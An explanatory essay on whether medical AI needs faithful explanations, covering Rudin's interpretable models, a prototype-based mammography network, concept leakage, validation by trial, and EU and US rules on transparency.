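The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that important decisions should rely on models people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a scoring system that adds a few whole-number points. Doctors already use hundreds of such scoring systems.

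Rudin argues that readable models are not generally less accurate, at least when the data are a table of meaningful findings. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted about as well on data from one Florida county. Longer forms also make mistakes more likely. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

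Neither example is medical, and the claim is harder to defend for images. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, prefers interpretable designs but points out that the studies in which AI matched medical experts at reading images all used deep neural networks. A decision tree is unlikely to replace these networks.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes uses if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods are. Even a hospital that rejects the rest of her argument could use that report to see how much accuracy it gains by accepting a black box.

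### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so users can't trust it and therefore can't trust the model either.

The argument assumes that an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. Some explanations are, but a short statement such as "A and B were enough" can be completely true of a model without reproducing it.

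An imitation can be trustworthy without being perfect. A street map leaves out most of a city but is still reliable for finding a street. A metro map gets the distances wrong, but passengers can rely on it for the order of the stations. A map would be untrustworthy if a tenth of its streets were in the wrong place and users couldn't tell which.

Suppose a simple rule matches a network's output for 900 of 1,000 patients. It matches for 784 of the 800 patients with complete records (98%), but for only 116 of the 200 with missing tests (58%). Doctors who know this breakdown, and not just the overall 90%, could reasonably use the rule to predict the network's output for patients with complete records and ignore it for the others.

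Doctors rarely get this information, and the experiment by Han and colleagues suggests they might not give it enough weight. Rudin's warning therefore applies to much current software, even though imperfection alone doesn't justify it.

Rudin's stronger argument is that an explanation can match every output and still be wrong about the evidence used. Her example is a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a second model built to imitate the program could reproduce its predictions fairly well using race, and a defendant could be told, wrongly, that race was the reason. Rudin proposes calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Medical software could easily adopt that wording.

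### A mammography network built to show its reasons

Interpretable designs for images often compare the patient's scan with stored examples, called prototypes. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends taking prototypes from real patients, so a doctor can open the matching record.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Rudin, built a network of this kind for masses on mammograms (*IAIA-BL*, 2021). The network first classifies the mass's margin, or edge, as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with radiating spikes, which suggest cancer).

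The early layers turn the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each holding a list of numbers. The network compares every cell with 11 prototypes from training images and gives each comparison a similarity score:

similarity = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here d is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A close match has a small d and so a high score. For each prototype, the network averages the nine best-matching cells. It then combines these averages into a score for each type of margin: c for circumscribed, i for indistinct and s for spiculated. Two short formulas turn the margin scores into a probability of cancer:

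m = −16c − 10i + 6s

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − 155)/100))

Suppose a mass has invented scores of −10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and 20 for spiculated. The network's formulas then give an m of 160 + 50 + 120 = 330 and a probability of 0.85. A radiologist can see which stored margins the mass resembled and work out how a different margin score would have changed the result. This part of the explanation is as exact as MYCIN's printout.

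Barnett and colleagues compared the network with an earlier prototype design and with an ordinary network, VGG-16, that had Grad-CAM heat maps:

| | Barnett and colleagues' network | Earlier prototype design | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for type of margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Share of highlighted area inside the lesion | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Share on the part of the margin a radiologist marked | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

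The readable network was as good as the ordinary one at classifying margins. Its AUC for predicting cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists. The test set had only about 75 masses, so the difference between the two networks could easily be due to chance.

The readable design did not prevent shortcuts. When the researchers first applied the earlier design to mammograms, it was highly accurate in validation but used parts of the image unrelated to the margin. They fixed this by having a radiologist mark the relevant areas on 30 images and penalising the network during training for responding elsewhere.

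Parts of the computation also remain hidden. A radiologist can see that the network scored two patches as similar, but not why. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, notes that prototypes can obscure whether colour, texture or shape produced the match. The location of a match may also mislead, because the cells come from the deep layers of a VGG-16 network, where a single cell can draw on most of the image. A match displayed at the edge of a mass could therefore depend partly on tissue elsewhere.

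Later designs try to reduce this problem. *This actually looks like that* (2024) describes a prototype network for finding drusen, deposits beneath the retina, in eye scans. All its prototypes came from areas that an expert had labeled as containing drusen. The researchers also covered the areas of a scan that best matched the prototypes, an edit that can show whether a network depends on those areas.

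Grote doubts that there is a sharp line between a model that is interpretable by design and one with an explanation added later. He asks whether it matters if an attention map is built into the last layers or added on top. Building in the explanation matters when the model must compute its answer from the displayed numbers, as it does with the three margin scores. A built-in picture of one layer doesn't have this advantage, because the network may use that layer in ways the picture doesn't show.

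### When a named concept carries something else

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) examines networks that first score named concepts, such as "increased tremors", and then use only those scores to reach an answer. Even though the answer depends only on these scores, they can mislead if they contain more information than their names suggest.

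One of their experiments used the same "at least two of three" rule as the three-symptom program. They gave the network names for only two of the three, called A and B here. Someone who knows only whether A and B are true can tell the answer when both are true or both are false, but must guess when exactly one is true. Half of the yes cases and half of the no cases are uncertain in this way. If every yes is paired with every no, both cases are uncertain in a quarter of the pairs. A guess ranks those pairs correctly half the time, so the best possible AUC is 1 − (1/4 × 1/2) = 0.875.

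The network had an AUC of 0.999. Its scores for A and B also contained hidden information about C, and either score alone could predict C with an AUC of about 0.75. A score of 0.7 for A might therefore mean "A is probably present", but the rest of the network also used its exact value as information about C. A reader who saw only the labels would think the answer depended only on A and B, when it also depended on C.

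In that experiment, the researchers trained the concept scores and the final answer together, which makes this kind of leakage more likely. Training the concepts first doesn't fully prevent it. In another experiment, they trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, using images that contained neither. A second network then used only those two scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. It should have been right 50% of the time but was right 69% of the time.

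Barnett and colleagues' network could have the same problem, because its cancer formula uses raw margin scores instead of a simple choice of margin type. But they trained the margin scores without using the cancer diagnoses, and a formula with three inputs leaves little room for hidden information. Researchers could check by replacing the scores with a radiologist's margin labels and seeing whether the AUC falls. A fall would show that the scores carry extra information, though it might be legitimate, such as how pronounced the spikes are.

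Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is harmless and even necessary. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a model limited to them will make avoidable mistakes. He recommends judging such models partly by how their answers change when an expert corrects a concept. For example, if a radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, its answer should change as an expert's would.

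This is a good test of whether a model uses a concept, but passing it doesn't show that the model uses nothing else. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that when the list is incomplete, users can't fully reconstruct the model's reasoning from it. So even without reducing accuracy, leakage may mislead a doctor who takes the named concepts as the whole reason. A label such as "other information in the image also affected this result" would help.

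### Testing the model instead of explaining it

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, whether a tool works matters more than how it works. Doctors often use treatments whose mechanisms they don't understand, and theories about mechanisms have often proved less reliable than careful trials. Choosing a readable model over a more accurate one also harms patients. London would therefore evaluate AI like other medical interventions, preferably in randomised trials. Other writers quoted by Blackman and Veerapen make the same argument, citing paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants as drugs whose mechanisms doctors don't understand.

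In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion because they found the explanations weak. A heat map may mark part of a lung without showing what the network found there, and readers tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. The researchers recommend validating models thoroughly instead of relying on explanations of single predictions.

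Grote mainly objects that other hospitals can learn less from a trial of software than from a trial of a drug. A tablet contains the same chemical everywhere, but a network's performance can change with the camera, the patients or the way staff record data. He cites software for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable.

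Blackman and Veerapen answer that a hospital can anticipate such failures by comparing its patients with those in the training data, and that a sensible explanation wouldn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. The comparison works for known differences, such as age, but not for ones that nobody has noticed, such as the reversed images at Mount Sinai.

An average trial result can also hide a model's failures in some patients, such as those with a collapsed lung but no chest drain. Separate results for those patients would reveal the fault, but researchers must first suspect that the model relies on the drains. Validation is the best evidence that a model helps patients overall, and investigating what the model relies on helps researchers decide which groups to test.

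### Explanations that help without being accurate

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that an explanation can be useful even if it does not reproduce the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and users might learn from simplified explanations in the same way.

They cite a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Those who received heat maps with the AI's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who received predictions alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, so the maps did more than make all the advice more persuasive. In a 2021 study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

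Such results refute a blanket rejection of post-hoc explanations. Critics also go too far in claiming that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is due to chance, a view that Hatherley and colleagues report. Some heat maps do clearly better than a random ordering in deletion tests, and exact Shapley values for decision trees do follow from the model, even if people misread them. But the experiments with clinicians showed that a benefit in one task doesn't carry over to the next, so developers would need to test each use.

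Hatherley and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risks. Software could make doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's, or wait 30 seconds. Hospitals could also give doctors what some philosophers call institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, how they looked for bias and how they worked with its users.

The best objection to Hatherley and colleagues' view appears in one of their own notes. A manager rejects a project, citing a lack of money. There really is no money, so the justification is good, but the manager's actual reason is that the project would threaten their own role. The manager would still reject it if money became available. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such a justification can't reliably guide anyone's actions.

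The same thing can happen with a risk score. Suppose software attributes a patient's high score to a low albumin result, and a nurse discovers that the result belongs to someone else. Correcting it will lower the score if albumin was the real reason. But if albumin was only a plausible reason, the score may not change, and the nurse will have spent time correcting the wrong thing. Whether an inaccurate explanation is good enough depends on how people will use it.

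### Evidence about the computation itself

A stricter rule would require developers to show what happens inside the model. Outputs alone could not distinguish the counting network from the pair network, so some claims about how a product works need internal evidence. Such evidence might also reveal a dangerous mechanism before it causes an error that anyone notices.

One objection is that nobody can do this routinely, because tracing a model's computation is slow and often fails. Hatherley and colleagues call research into models' internal mechanisms promising, but they don't propose it as a condition for using medical AI. Gaps in medical knowledge are another obstacle. As Grote notes, many diseases have no known biological markers, so experts who found an unfamiliar pattern inside a model might not be able to tell whether it was a misleading shortcut or a real sign of disease.

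It seems practical to make the more modest requirement that developers support only the claims they make, with evidence suited to each claim. If they say that a model uses a finding, they should show that changing the finding changes the output. If they say that the model combines findings internally in a particular way, they should test this by intervening on the part that supposedly combines them.

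Some developers already do part of this. Grote describes how Nenad Tomašev and colleagues checked a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the predictions changed, and tested whether the network could also predict known markers of kidney injury. Grote considers this a useful check but no guarantee of stable performance, because the network has so many inputs.

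### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require many medical systems to be transparent, but most of those rules don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates. The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I start on 2 August 2028.

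Most diagnostic software falls under Annex I, because EU law treats it as a medical device and requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III covers some other health uses, such as triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare.

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, says rules are needed partly because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. But the Act does not directly require explanations to be faithful. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, such as a hospital. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

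A company might meet these requirements with clear instructions, accuracy figures and a list of known weaknesses, without explaining individual predictions. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would be harder to defend. If it leads doctors to think that a program responded to the lungs when it responded to age, they are not interpreting the output correctly. But an inspector might never notice, because no official standard yet explains how to check for this. According to the European Parliament, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns how companies manage quality.

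Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers decisions that a deployer makes using most Annex III systems, so it could help a patient whom triage software ranked low, but generally not one diagnosed with the help of an image reader. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could do this truthfully without knowing how the model works, for example by saying that a nurse followed the software's ranking. If the hospital also invented a reason for the ranking, it would misdescribe the system's role, but the patient could not easily find out.

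Data protection law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions made solely by automated means. Rudin doubted whether explanations under this law had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. An explanation that is merely plausible should not meet this requirement. The court also said it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which a company can check by running the model again.

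These rights matter less in medicine because a doctor usually makes the final decision. They could still apply if the doctor's part is a formality, since the same court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when someone else relies on it heavily.

### What US law requires

In the United States, explanations can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program. Under a 2016 law, decision support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so a program that reads chest X-rays is a device no matter how good its explanations are.

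The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how well it performed in validation. The software should also point out relevant information about the patient, including missing or unusual data.

Whether a plausible but unfaithful explanation would be enough depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the medical grounds for a recommendation. A doctor who reads that a guideline recommends a drug for patients like hers can check the guideline and the chart and decide for herself. She doesn't need to know whether the guideline determined the program's output.

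But the law refers to the basis for the software's recommendation. If a language model recommends a drug because of the patient's age and then cites a guideline, the doctor has reviewed a good argument for the drug but not the program's basis for choosing it. This reading fits the wording better, though it would be hard to enforce. It would also exclude many language models from the exemption, because their developers can't show that the written reasons determined the answer. MYCIN's printed rules would satisfy either reading.

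### What each use requires

These laws apply the same general words to very different uses of an explanation. A doctor checking a diagnosis against the chart needs reasons that are true of the patient. Those reasons can come from a textbook, as long as nobody claims the model relied on them. A developer looking for faults needs to know what the model relied on, because a medically sound explanation that misstates this can hide the fault.

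Patients may need an explanation of their condition or of the program's output. A doctor can support a claim about the patient, such as "Your scan shows fluid in the lung, which suggests an infection", without the software. "The program rated you as high-risk because of your age" is a claim about the program, and someone has to test whether it is true. A patient who contests a decision usually needs the second kind of explanation, because challenging a reason that played no part in the decision would not help them. They also need to know how much the doctor relied on the program.

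Anyone who tests a claim by rerunning a language model should also repeat the unchanged question and try removing several findings together.

| Use of the explanation | Does it need to be faithful? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a diagnosis against the chart | No, if it makes claims only about the patient | Look up each finding in the record and check that it favours this diagnosis over the alternatives |
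| Finding faults in a model | Yes | Edit or remove the suspected cue, compare the effect with similar edits elsewhere, and test the model on patients without the cue |
| Informing a patient | Only for claims about what the software relied on | Check medical claims against the record and medical evidence; check claims about the software by changing the input and rerunning it |
| Contesting a decision | Yes, for the software's part in it | Correct the disputed information, rerun the model, and check from the records whether staff followed its output |
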